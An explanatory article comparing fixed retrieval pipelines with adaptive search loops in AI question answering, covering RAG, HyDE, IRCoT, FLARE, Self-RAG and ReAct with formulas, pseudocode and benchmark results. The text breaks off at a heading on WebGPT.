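# Fixed Retrieval Pipelines and Adaptive Search Loops in AI Question Answering

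## How language models answer questions with search

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a language model receives passages from a collection of documents as part of its input. A language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing stores some facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. RAG adds a source of facts that people can read, correct and replace.

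RAG systems differ mostly in how they organise searches. In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the sequence of steps before any question arrives, such as searching once with the user's words and then answering. In an adaptive loop, the model selects each step as it goes and can change its approach based on the search results.

### Why models need search

A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists the consequences. What the model knows may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and it does not include a client's files or yesterday's news. Further training could add such facts, but it requires access to the parameters, which the makers of many models withhold, and it can damage abilities the model already had. When a model does not know the answer, it often invents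 one instead of saying so.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) showed how much a model's answers can depend on the documents it searches. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks for their model to search. Then, without retraining the model, they swapped in a copy from December 2016 and asked about 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between those dates. When the system searched the copy from the matching year, it correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's copy, it named 12% and 4%, respectively.

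Newer models show the same advantage. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a recent model, reports that a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. The developers still want their model to know a good deal by itself, partly because knowledge of a subject helps it write better queries. Two OpenAI charts, covering models of the GPT-5 generation and slightly earlier, allow a rougher comparison. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates of made-up content as high as 37.7% among seven models. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers only five of the seven and shows no rate above 5.7%.

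### The parts of a search system

The document collection is whatever the system may search, such as Wikipedia, a company's contracts, or the web. The system sends a text called a query to the retriever, the search component, which returns the best-matching passages. Designers often run both a word-matching retriever and an embedding retriever. A word-matching retriever, such as BM25, scores each passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. An embedding retriever converts queries and passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's.

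A model cannot read the whole collection because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, is limited. The instructions, the question, the passages and the model's own writing so far must all fit inside. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for retrievers, describes a widely used test collection of 5,233,329 Wikipedia passages averaging 46 words, or about 240 million words in total. The version of GPT-3 that researchers were using in 2022 could take in about 8,000 word pieces. Later models can take in far more, but a retriever is still useful because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the more text a model receives, the more it tends to overlook what lies in the middle.

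### A question that takes two searches

Suppose a system is asked which political party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. One passage in its collection says that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor, from 2002 to 2010, but does not mention her party. Another passage says that Lingle is a Republican, but a search for "sixth governor of Hawaii" does not find it. A search for "Linda Lingle" does, so the system needs the first passage to learn whose party to look up.

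This example comes from *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026), a study that deleted passages from a model's search results one at a time to see what changed. The original question was longer and also mentioned that the governor had passed bills against global warming. The paper gives two slightly inconsistent accounts of what the first search found. In the introduction, it yields only the governor's name. Later in the paper, the model also learns at that step that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962, which would have made a second search unnecessary. The introduction's version is the useful illustration here.

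Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it requires facts from several documents. The Hawaii question comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of about 113,000 questions collected from paid online workers, who wrote most of them from pairs of linked Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers use the term "bridge entity" for the person or thing that a reader must identify first. To find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader must first learn that he is Thom Yorke, who is the bridge entity. Of 100 questions the researchers sampled and sorted by hand, 42 required this step.

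Some multi-hop questions need two documents but have no such link to find, so the searches don't have to happen in a particular order. For example, "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" already contains both names, so a system could write both queries before running either.

### What any such system must settle

Whoever builds the system, and however it works, something has to settle five matters for each question.

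1. Whether to search at all. A large model may well know Lingle's party from training, in which case a search costs time and adds little. Unfortunately models are poor judges of where their own knowledge ends.
2. What to ask. The user's question is the obvious first query, but it is often a bad one, since people do not phrase questions the way documents phrase answers.
3. What to do with the results. In the system that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied, the retriever finds 50 paragraphs, another model re-sorts them, and only the top ten enter the context window. Other systems summarise the passages or cut out the irrelevant parts.
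4. What to do next. After reading the Lingle passage, a system might search for the name, reword the original query, turn to a different source or answer.
5. When to stop. A system that stops after the Lingle passage has no evidence of the party, while one that never stops keeps paying for searches that add nothing. The Hawaii system had a limit of four searches.

### Feedback and control

RAG systems differ in feedback and control. A system has feedback if a later search depends on what an earlier search returned. The final answer depends on the retrieved passages in every RAG system, so that does not count as feedback here. Control refers to whether the model or the designer's code decides on the later search. Feedback and control are easy to confuse, but they vary independently, and systems exist with all four combinations.

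| | The designer's code decides | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| **No search depends on earlier results** | The code searches once, using the user's question as the query, and the model answers from the results. | The model writes a list of queries before seeing any results. The code runs the whole list, and the model answers. |
| **Later searches depend on earlier results** | After each search the model writes a sentence of reasoning, and the code always uses that sentence as the next query. | After each search the model chooses whether to answer or to search again, and writes any new query itself. |

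Lewis and colleagues built the simplest kind of system, which searches once and then answers. On the Hawaii question, it would retrieve the Lingle passage but could not search again to follow it up.

Having the model write the queries in advance does not help much here. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning by AI agents, describe "plan before action", in which the model drafts a plan and then carries it out, as the common strategy in systems that coordinate several tools. A list of queries drafted before any search cannot include Lingle's name unless the model already knows it. Queries written in advance would work well for the basketball question. A plan with a gap, such as "search for the party of whoever the first search names", already involves feedback, because the system fills the gap with something it found.

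The Hawaii question therefore needs feedback, which a designer can supply with a fixed rule. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this. Its example is finding the country where a roller coaster called Lost Gravity was made. The page about the ride does not mention the country, so a system must first find out that Mack Rides built it and then look up that company. In the 2022 system, the model writes one sentence of reasoning after each search, and the code sends that sentence to the retriever as the next query. The loop ends when a sentence contains the words "answer is", or after eight steps. Given the Hawaii question, the model might write "The sixth governor of Hawaii was Linda Lingle", and the code would search for that sentence. Such a system is a rule-driven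 loop. In a reason-and-act loop, the model alternates reasoning with actions such as searching and chooses each action itself, as the system in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study did.

Surveys disagree about how to classify the rule-driven loop. Liu and colleagues list Khot's system as an example of "agentic" search, alongside systems in which the model picks its own actions. Tang and colleagues reserve the word for systems in which the model decides, so they group Khot's system with workflows whose control flow (the order of the steps, including repeats and the stopping point) the designer fixed in advance. The second classification is more useful for working out what the model's control contributes. Comparing a single search with a reason-and-act loop changes both feedback and control, so either could explain a better score.

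Even so, the division between code and model is less clear than it looks in a table. In the rule-driven loop, the model supplies the words of every query and can end the loop by writing "answer is", but it cannot skip a search or send a query other than its latest sentence. The reason-and-act loop also has rules set by its designers. The developers of the Hawaii system limited it to four searches, told the model never to repeat a query and settled on ten passages per search. It makes more sense to ask what controls each of the five decisions than what controls the whole system.

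### How researchers score these systems

A correct answer does not prove that the search worked. Lewis and colleagues found that, in one question set, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A wrong answer can mean either that the search missed the evidence or that the model did not use it. Researchers therefore score answers and searches separately.

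For short answers the usual measures are exact match and F1, both in the form that *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier question-answering dataset, gave them. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Then

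F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference answer is "Republican" and the system answers "Republican Party", the exact match score is 0. Precision is 1/2 because one of the two words in the system's answer is in the reference, and recall is 1 because the answer includes the reference's only word, so F1 is 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the system's answer gets its highest score against any of them. The final score is the average over all questions.

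Exact match and F1 compare words without accounting for their meaning. If the reference answer is "Republican Party", the answer "Democratic Party" earns an F1 of 0.5 because it shares the word "Party", while "GOP", another name for the Republican Party, earns zero. Human answers in *SQuAD* scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, losing points mostly because they included or left out inessential words.

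Recall, the simplest measure of the search itself, is the share of the needed passages that the system retrieved. The dataset's makers mark which passages are needed. A system that finds the Lingle passage but misses the party passage has a recall of 1/2. A system could reach perfect recall by retrieving everything, so recall means little without a limit on the number of passages, which Khot and colleagues set at 15.

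Recall takes no account of order. A needed passage counts the same in first place as in tenth, and for that reason *BEIR* uses nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. *LaPraDoR* (2022), a paper on training retrievers, sets out the version for passages that are either relevant or not. Let rᵢ be 1 if the passage in place i is relevant and 0 otherwise. The discounted gain is

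DCG@10 = r₁/log₂(2) + r₂/log₂(3) + … + r₁₀/log₂(11),

so a relevant passage counts for less the further down it appears. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1.

For a question with two relevant passages, the best ordering puts them in places 1 and 2, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. A retriever that puts them in places 1 and 3 gets a DCG of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and an nDCG@10 of 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. If it puts them in places 3 and 7, the DCG is 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the nDCG@10 is 0.51. Recall is perfect in both cases. BM25 averages an nDCG@10 of 0.603 on the HotpotQA questions in *BEIR*, with the question itself as the query.

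The measure suits a person scanning a list from the top better than it suits a model that reads all ten passages. A search that puts the Lingle passage first but misses the party passage scores 1/1.63, or 0.61. A search that returns both passages, in places 3 and 7, scores 0.51, although only the second search gives the model everything it needs to answer.

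## Systems in which the designer sets the steps

Tang and colleagues list four workflows in which the designer fixes the order of steps in advance, from the least flexible to the most. A linear workflow runs each step once. A branching workflow runs several paths in parallel and merges their outputs. An iterative workflow alternates between searching and writing over several rounds. A recursive workflow splits a question into parts and applies the same procedure to each part. Iterative and recursive workflows also need a rule for when to repeat, which the designer writes.

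### The original single pass

The system that Lewis and colleagues built in 2020 is linear. For a question x, it estimates the probability of an answer y as

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the k passages z that the retriever scores highest. During training, k was 5 or 10.

The first term, p(z | x), is the weight the embedding retriever gives passage z for question x. One network turns the question into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each passage. The retriever scores a passage by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A passage that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight.

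The second term, p(y | x, z), is the probability that the generator, the language model that writes the answer, produces y when its input is the question plus passage z. The system computes this by multiplying the probabilities of the words in y, each given the words before it. The formula is approximate because it ignores the millions of passages outside the top k.

Suppose the Hawaii question brings up two passages, and neither mentions Lingle's party. The retriever gives 0.7 to the passage that names her as the sixth governor and 0.3 to one about the state's long line of Democratic governors. With the first passage as input, the generator gives "Republican" a probability of 0.5 and "Democratic" 0.4. With the second, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The totals for these made-up numbers are

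- Republican: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38
- Democratic: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55

and the system gives the wrong answer. Nothing in the formula stands for a second search, so the system cannot look Lingle up, however close the totals are.

The same formula allowed Lewis and colleagues to train the retriever and the generator together to make the reference answers more probable, without labelling any passage as the right one. Since p(z | x) is inside the sum, training raised the weight of passages that made a correct answer more likely. The researchers kept the passage network fixed, because changing it would have meant recomputing the number lists for all 21 million passages.

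A second version of the system does the sum separately for each word, so different words can draw on different passages. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied mostly on one passage for the title "A Farewell to Arms" and on another for "The Sun Also Rises". But both passages came from the same search, so this version is no better able to answer the Hawaii question.

On the Natural Questions dataset, the first version scored 44.5% on exact match. The best model without search scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and Lewis and colleagues' generator had 400 million.

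### The pipeline of today

Most later systems do not use the weighted sum. Tang and colleagues describe the current default as pasting the question and all the selected passages into a single input, which works with any model that can read that much text. Designers have added other steps before and after the search.

A router first determines whether a question needs a search and, in some systems, how much searching. The simplest routers prompt the model to state whether it can answer without a search, though its response is often wrong. A system called Rowen instead gets an answer from the model, then repeats the question in other words, in another language or to another model, and searches if the answers conflict.

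Next, a query rewriter turns the question into text worded more like the documents. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed doing this with Hypothetical Document Embeddings (HyDE). A language model makes up a paragraph that answers the question, and the system searches for real passages that resemble it. The idea is that even a false answer looks more like the passage a searcher wants than the question does.

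In detail, the model writes N such paragraphs, d₁ to d_N. An embedding network f turns each one into a list of numbers, and the system searches with the average

v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1),

where q is the question itself. Gao and colleagues expect many of the paragraphs to contain errors. They argue that the embedding is a compressed version of the text, so it keeps the general subject and loses most of the invented details.

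An embedding retriever trained without labelled examples of good search results scored 0.445 nDCG@10 on a set of web queries from 2019. HyDE raised its score to 0.613, compared with 0.506 for BM25. Gao and colleagues also tried HyDE on a version trained with such examples, which scored 0.621 on its own. HyDE raised that score to 0.674 when GPT-3 wrote the made-up paragraphs, but lowered it to 0.602 when a much smaller model wrote them.

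With the Hawaii question, HyDE depends on what the model remembers. If the made-up paragraph says that Linda Lingle, a Republican, was the sixth governor, a single search could easily find both of the passages the system needs. If it says that the sixth governor was Ben Cayetano, a Democrat who was actually the fifth, the paragraph is about the wrong person, and compression won't remove that error. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) addresses the weaknesses of invented documents with relevance feedback, an older technique in which someone judges the results of a first search and the system adjusts the query to match the good ones. In the paper's version, a language model judges the results.

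The retriever then fetches a few dozen candidates, and a reranker sorts them again. An embedding retriever is fast because it processes every passage in advance, so it never compares the words of a passage directly with those of the question. Many rerankers do make that comparison, which is fast enough for fifty passages but would take far too long for millions. One of them, RankGPT, has a language model sort the candidates a few at a time, moving a window along the list. The generator reads the top passages and writes the answer.

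For the Hawaii question, the router calls for a search and the rewriter produces something like "political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii". The retriever returns fifty passages about Lingle's term, other governors and Hawaiian politics. These may include the passage that gives Lingle's party, since it probably shares a few words with the query. But the reranker compares passages with the query, and this one doesn't mention that Lingle was the sixth governor, so it could easily miss the top ten. The generator then has the name without the party. It might supply the party from its training data, guess, or reply that the passages don't include it, but the pipeline doesn't search again.

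The extra steps don't fix the original problem, because they all work from the same question and none uses Lingle's name to search again. They also add new sources of error. Tang and colleagues point out that routers and rewriters act before the system has retrieved any evidence, and that a mistake by either shows up only as a worse answer, with no sign of its cause.

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, go further, calling the standard pipeline severely brittle on questions that require a lot of knowledge or several documents. That criticism is fair for the Hawaii question but too harsh for questions that a single passage can answer. Tang and colleagues still recommend a linear workflow for simple questions on a well-organised collection.

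### Several queries at once

A branching workflow can send more than one query. The model splits the user's question into smaller ones, the code runs all the searches at the same time, and the generator reads the combined results. The user waits little longer than the slowest search takes.

This suits questions like the basketball one, which already name everything the system has to look up. Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024) wrote sample decompositions for a baseline system in *From RAG to RICHES*. One splits the question of whether James Cameron and Christopher Nolan have the same profession into a query about each man. The baseline ran its queries one after another, but these two could run at the same time. In another sample, the Lost Gravity question, the second query names the manufacturer, Mack Rides, so it has to wait for the first search unless the model already knows that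 name.

Parallel queries can sometimes avoid this problem. For the Hawaii question, the model could send "sixth governor of Hawaii" together with "list of Hawaii governors by party". If the collection contains such a list, the second query finds the answer without needing Lingle's name. If that query returns an article about state elections instead, the model cannot revise it, because the system has no step for trying again after the results come back. Sending more queries improves the odds of finding the answer, but it also returns more passages, which must share the limited space in the context window.

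### IRCoT: the latest sentence becomes the query

Iterative workflows do use the results of one search in the next. The system by Khot and colleagues that searches with each new sentence of reasoning is called IRCoT, short for "interleaved retrieval guided by chain-of-thought". Chain-of-thought is the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

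```
passages  = search(question, K)
reasoning = empty

repeat up to 8 times:
    sentence = first sentence the model writes,
               given passages, question and reasoning
    add sentence to reasoning
    if sentence contains "answer is":
        leave the loop
    add search(sentence, K) to passages, up to 15 in total

return the model's answer, given passages and question
```

K is the number of passages each search retrieves. The researchers tried values from 2 to 8 and kept whichever worked best on 100 practice questions. If the model writes several sentences at once, the code keeps only the first, so that each sentence gets its own search before the model writes the next.

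When the loop ends, the last line of the code sets the reasoning aside and has the model answer the question again from the collected passages. Khot and colleagues found that this worked better than taking the answer from the loop's reasoning.

On the Hawaii question, the code searches with the sentence "The sixth governor of Hawaii was Linda Lingle" and finds her party. The model then writes "Linda Lingle is a Republican." The system now has everything it needs, but the code searches again because this sentence doesn't contain the words "answer is". The loop ends only when the model writes "So the answer is: Republican".

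Khot and colleagues compared the loop with a single search, allowing each at most 15 passages. With GPT-3 as the model, the loop's recall was 11.3 points higher on HotpotQA and 22.6 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of multi-hop questions. F1 rose by 7.1 and 13.2 points. On another set, IIRC, recall rose by 21.2 points but F1 did not improve. The researchers think many of the facts were already stored in GPT-3, since it did about as well on that set without searching. With the loop, a model with 3 billion parameters also did better than GPT-3, which was 58 times larger, did with a single search.

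Those models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows that the gains came from searching repeatedly with text that built on earlier results. They cannot have come from letting the model choose its next action, because the model in the loop had no such choice.

### Iter-RetGen: the whole answer becomes the query

Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, let the model finish an entire answer before searching again. Their system, Iter-RetGen, joins that answer to the original question and uses the combined text as the next query. In round t, the model M writes

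yₜ = M(D(yₜ₋₁ + q), q),

where q is the question, yₜ₋₁ is the answer from the round before, reasoning included, and D(…) is the set of passages that a search for the combined text returns. The first round has no previous answer, so it searches with the question alone. The designer picks the number of rounds, T, and the system returns the last answer.

The researchers give an example in which a wrong answer still made a good query. The question asked for the height of the player who won the 2015 Rising Star award in Australian football. The first search found a page that named the winner, Jesse Hogan, but did not give his height, and the model wrongly wrote that he was 198 cm tall. Because that answer contained his name, the second search found a page about him, and the model corrected the figure to 195 cm.

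On HotpotQA, with a language model judging the answers, accuracy was 65.5% after one round, 71.2% after two and 73.4% after four. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 41.0% in the second round and then stayed about the same. The largest gain came in the second round, the first in which the query contains anything from an earlier search.

Shao and colleagues object that in loops like IRCoT, the model writes each sentence without the results of later searches. This limitation is less serious because IRCoT uses all its retrieved passages together to produce its final answer. Their own system replaces its passages in every round, so a useful passage from the first search is lost unless the second search finds it again. It also runs all its rounds even if the first answer was correct.

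### FLARE: a search when the model is unsure

IRCoT and Iter-RetGen search on a fixed schedule. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method designed to search only when the model lacks the facts. The code first searches with the user's question. The model then drafts the next sentence of its answer without any retrieved passages, and the code checks the probability that the model gave to each word piece in the draft. If any probability is below a threshold θ, the code searches and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. Otherwise, the sentence stays. This repeats for each sentence until the answer is complete. The system never searches after the start if θ is 0, and it searches for every sentence if θ is 1.

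FLARE bases its search query on the draft sentence, so an error in the draft can mislead the search. In the paper's example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for that sentence could return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore either removes the low-probability words from the query or has another model write a question that those words would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

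On the Hawaii question, suppose θ is 0.8 and the system has already established that the governor was Lingle. The model drafts "Lingle is a member of the Democratic Party" and gives "Democratic" a probability of 0.55. The code removes that word, searches with the rest of the sentence and finds the right party. If the model had given it 0.85 instead, the code would have kept the sentence without searching.

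So FLARE depends on low probability being a good sign of missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it usually is, but FLARE still misses mistakes made when the model is confident. It can also search unnecessarily, because a word can have a low probability when there are several good ways to phrase a sentence.

Mishra and colleagues call FLARE "Active RAG" and describe it as a single pass through the answer that cannot correct text it has already written. That is true of finished sentences, but the method's purpose is to rewrite the sentence in progress.

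Jiang and colleagues also tried letting the model choose when to search. They gave it examples that showed how to write a search command, including the query, whenever it needed information. They found that its queries could be unreliable, at least with models they could not train further, and made the probability rule their main method.

### Self-RAG: markers that the model has learned to write

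In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) did train the model, adding special markers to its vocabulary. Before each sentence, the model writes a marker that indicates whether to search. If the marker calls for a search, the code, rather than the model, builds the query from the user's question and the sentence the model has just written.

Other markers rate the results. The model takes each retrieved passage separately and writes a possible next sentence from it. It also marks whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence, and how useful the sentence is on a scale from 1 to 5. The code then gives each candidate sentence a score:

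score = p(sentence) + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness.

Here p(sentence) is the probability the model gave to the sentence. Each of the other three quantities is the probability of the best possible marker of that type, divided by the total probability of all markers of that type. If the model gives "fully supported" 0.6, "partially supported" 0.3 and "no support" 0.1, the support value is 0.6. The designer can adjust the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, for example by giving support a large weight if accuracy matters most. The code keeps the highest-scoring candidates and extends them until the answer is complete.

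For the Hawaii question, the first search could lead to the sentence "The sixth governor of Hawaii was Linda Lingle." If the model then calls for another search, the query will contain her name and will probably find her party. If the model doesn't call for another search, it writes the party from memory.

Self-RAG gives the model more control than FLARE does. In both systems the model's output triggers the search, but FLARE's code uses probabilities the model produces while generating text to determine when to search. In Self-RAG, the model writes a marker whose only purpose is to request or decline a search, which is why some surveys classify the system as agentic. The designer can regain some control by setting a threshold for the marker's probability. The lower the threshold, the more often the system searches, regardless of which marker the model would have written.

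### Adaptive-RAG: choosing the number of rounds in advance

Loops are wasteful for easy questions. *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Paris is the capital of what?", which a model can answer without searching. The system uses a small language model to sort each question into one of three classes before any search. Class A questions go straight to the main model, class B questions get one search, and class C questions go to a loop with several rounds. The loop follows its own rules for wording queries and stopping.

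To train the classifier, the researchers ran the three methods on a large set of questions and labelled each question with the simplest method that answered it correctly. If all three failed, they labelled the question B if it came from a single-document set and C if it came from a multi-hop set.

This saves much manual labelling, but it counts lucky guesses as successes. If a system makes one search for the Hawaii question, finds only Lingle's name and correctly guesses "Republican", the question gets the label B. The classifier would then learn to send similar questions to a single search, where the system would have to guess again. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong.

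Adaptive-RAG also can't change a question's class after assigning it. If the single search for a class B question finds only half the answer, the question still stays in class B. The system therefore adapts to the question, but only the loop in class C responds to search results.

### Recursive workflows

Recursive workflows, the last of Tang and colleagues' four types, adapt by splitting questions. One system, RA-ISF, first checks whether the model can answer from memory and then whether the retrieved passages are enough. If both checks fail, it breaks the question into smaller ones and repeats the checks on each. Another, Tree of Clarifications, splits an ambiguous question into its possible meanings and keeps splitting until it can answer every one.

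Splitting the Hawaii question is not enough. The code must also replace "that person" in the second part, "Which party did that person belong to?", with the answer to the first, as an iterative workflow does.

### Feedback without a choice of steps

The table shows what controls each part of the five systems that researchers have built around loops.

| System | What triggers a search | What supplies the query | What ends the process |
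|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | Any new sentence without "answer is" | The model's latest sentence, unchanged | The words "answer is", or eight steps |
| Iter-RetGen | The start of each round | The question plus the model's last answer | A set number of rounds |
| FLARE | A low-probability word in a draft sentence | The draft without its doubtful words, or a question about them | The end of the answer |
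| Self-RAG | A marker from the model, or a threshold on its probability | The question plus the latest sentence | The end of the answer |
| Adaptive-RAG | A classifier, before the first search | The question, or the chosen loop's rule | The chosen method's own rule |

All of them can have feedback, though Adaptive-RAG has it only when it chooses the loop. Jiang and colleagues' general formula for systems of this kind makes it easy to see why. The query at step t is

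qₜ = qry(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the user's question and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the pieces of text that the model has written so far. The designer chooses the function qry. In IRCoT, for example, it simply returns the latest sentence. But the model wrote that text with passages from earlier searches in its input, so those passages affect the next query. If the first passage had named somebody else as the sixth governor, the model would probably have repeated that name and the code would have searched for it. The query would be different, but the function that produced it would be the same.

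Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering*, classify IRCoT as under rule-based control. They put ReAct in the same group because they count instructions in a prompt as rules, even though ReAct's model chooses between searching and answering. This makes the category too broad to separate a model that follows a set sequence from one that chooses its next action. They also say that IRCoT stops when it runs out of steps, but they omit that it also stops when the model writes "answer is".

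A fixed loop can do little about a bad result, as that rule shows. Suppose the second search on the Hawaii question returns nothing about Lingle's party. The model can only write another sentence, which the code uses as the next search query. If the code checks for "answer is" without the colon that normally follows, the sentence "The passages do not say what the answer is" will stop the loop even though it needs another search.

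## Reason-and-act loops, in which the model chooses the next step

IRCoT uses every sentence the model writes as a search query. In a reason-and-act loop, the model instead writes thoughts, which stay in the context window, and commands, which the code carries out. The model can therefore reason about one thing and search for another, and its next step doesn't have to be a search.

### The ReAct loop

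Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced the design. They start with a set A of actions, such as searching, and enlarge it to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L contains every possible piece of text. An action from A produces a result, which the code adds to the context. An action from L is a thought. It changes nothing outside the context and returns no result, but it influences whatever the model writes afterwards.

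For questions about Wikipedia, A has three actions. `search[title]` returns the first five sentences of the page with that title, or five similar titles if no such page exists. `lookup[text]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the text, like the find function in a browser. `finish[answer]` ends the run. The researchers deliberately made the search weak so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page.

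```
context = worked examples + question

repeat up to 7 times:
    thought, action = what the model writes, given context
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    if action is search[title]:
        result = first 5 sentences of the page,
                 or 5 similar titles
    if action is lookup[text]:
        result = next sentence on the page with that text
    add thought, action and result to context

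return no answer
```

The model only writes the command, such as `search[Linda Lingle]`. The surrounding code recognises it, fetches the page and pastes sentences from the page into the model's input. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness.

Yao and colleagues wrote six complete runs by hand and put them at the start of the input to their main model, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, instead of training it to use the format. One of the six gives the model an example of recovering from an unhelpful search result. The question is about the elevation of an area that turns out to be the High Plains, but a search for "High Plains" returns only a note that the name refers to two different regions. The next action is a search for "High Plains (United States)".

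### A change of course on the Hawaii question

The Hawaii question allows a similar mix-up. Hawaii was a US territory before it became a state in 1959, and the territory also had a sixth governor, Wallace Farrington. The full question is about a governor who passed bills against global warming, which rules Farrington out. The ReAct run below is invented, but the facts about the governors are real.

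| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the sixth governor of Hawaii, then that person's party. | search[sixth governor of Hawaii] | No page has this title. Similar titles include "Wallace Rider Farrington" and "Governor of Hawaii". |
| 2 | Farrington may be the one. | search[Wallace Rider Farrington] | Farrington was the sixth governor of the Territory of Hawaii, from 1921 to 1929. |
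| 3 | Nobody passed bills against global warming in the 1920s. The question must mean the sixth governor of the state. | search[Governor of Hawaii] | The governor of Hawaii is the head of the state government. |
| 4 | The opening doesn't list the governors. The rest of the page might. | lookup[sixth] | Linda Lingle, the sixth governor of the state, served from 2002 to 2010. |
| 5 | Those dates fit. I still need her party. | search[Linda Lingle] | Lingle, a Republican, was governor from 2002 to 2010. |
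| 6 | That answers the question. | finish[Republican] | |

At step 3, the model drops Farrington and tries another page, even though he fits the plan from step 1 well enough that it could have gone on to look up his party.

This would be harder with IRCoT. If its model wrote that Farrington governed too early, the code would use that sentence as its search query. Because the query would include Farrington's name, it would probably return more pages about him.

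Farrington was also a Republican, so a system that picked him would have the wrong governor but still give the right answer, and exact match would score that answer as correct.

The loop makes step 3 possible but does not guarantee it. Later critics of ReAct examined how often models change course after a bad result.

### The first tests

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a set of claims that the system must label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or not possible to settle either way from it. They compared ReAct with two other setups of the same model, one that reasoned without searching and one that searched without writing thoughts.

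| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Acting alone | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning alone, majority of 21 tries | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, then the majority method if ReAct gives no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The majority method, then ReAct if no answer wins half the tries | 34.2% | 64.6% |

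Combining thoughts with actions scored about two points higher than acting alone on each dataset. But on HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than the same model without any search. The weak search tool may partly explain this. Specialised systems that other researchers had trained for these datasets scored much higher, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

The best results came from combining ReAct with the majority method. The code switches between them in both directions by a designer's rule, counting either steps or votes, although Yao and colleagues describe the model as deciding when to switch. None of the methods in the table is a rule-driven loop with search, since even the acting-only method lets the model choose its actions. These tests therefore cannot show how much ReAct gained from that choice.

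The researchers also read 100 HotpotQA runs from ReAct and 100 from reasoning alone, each set split evenly between right and wrong answers. Among the right answers, 6% of ReAct's rested on invented facts or faulty reasoning, compared with 14% for reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the wrong answers from reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. These percentages come from only 50 runs each, but the difference between 56% and zero is too large to be luck.

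Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of failures when the model reasoned without searching. These errors included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, searches returned nothing useful and the model had trouble finding a new approach. Allowing more steps would not have helped, because fewer than 1% of the successful HotpotQA runs needed all seven allowed steps.

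Smaller versions of PaLM handled the ReAct format badly when given only examples in the prompt, and ReAct performed worst of the four basic methods. After the models were trained on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct performed best of the four. With ReAct, the trained 62-billion-parameter model then beat the 540-billion-parameter model using any method that relied on prompt examples alone.

### WebGPT, a forerunner

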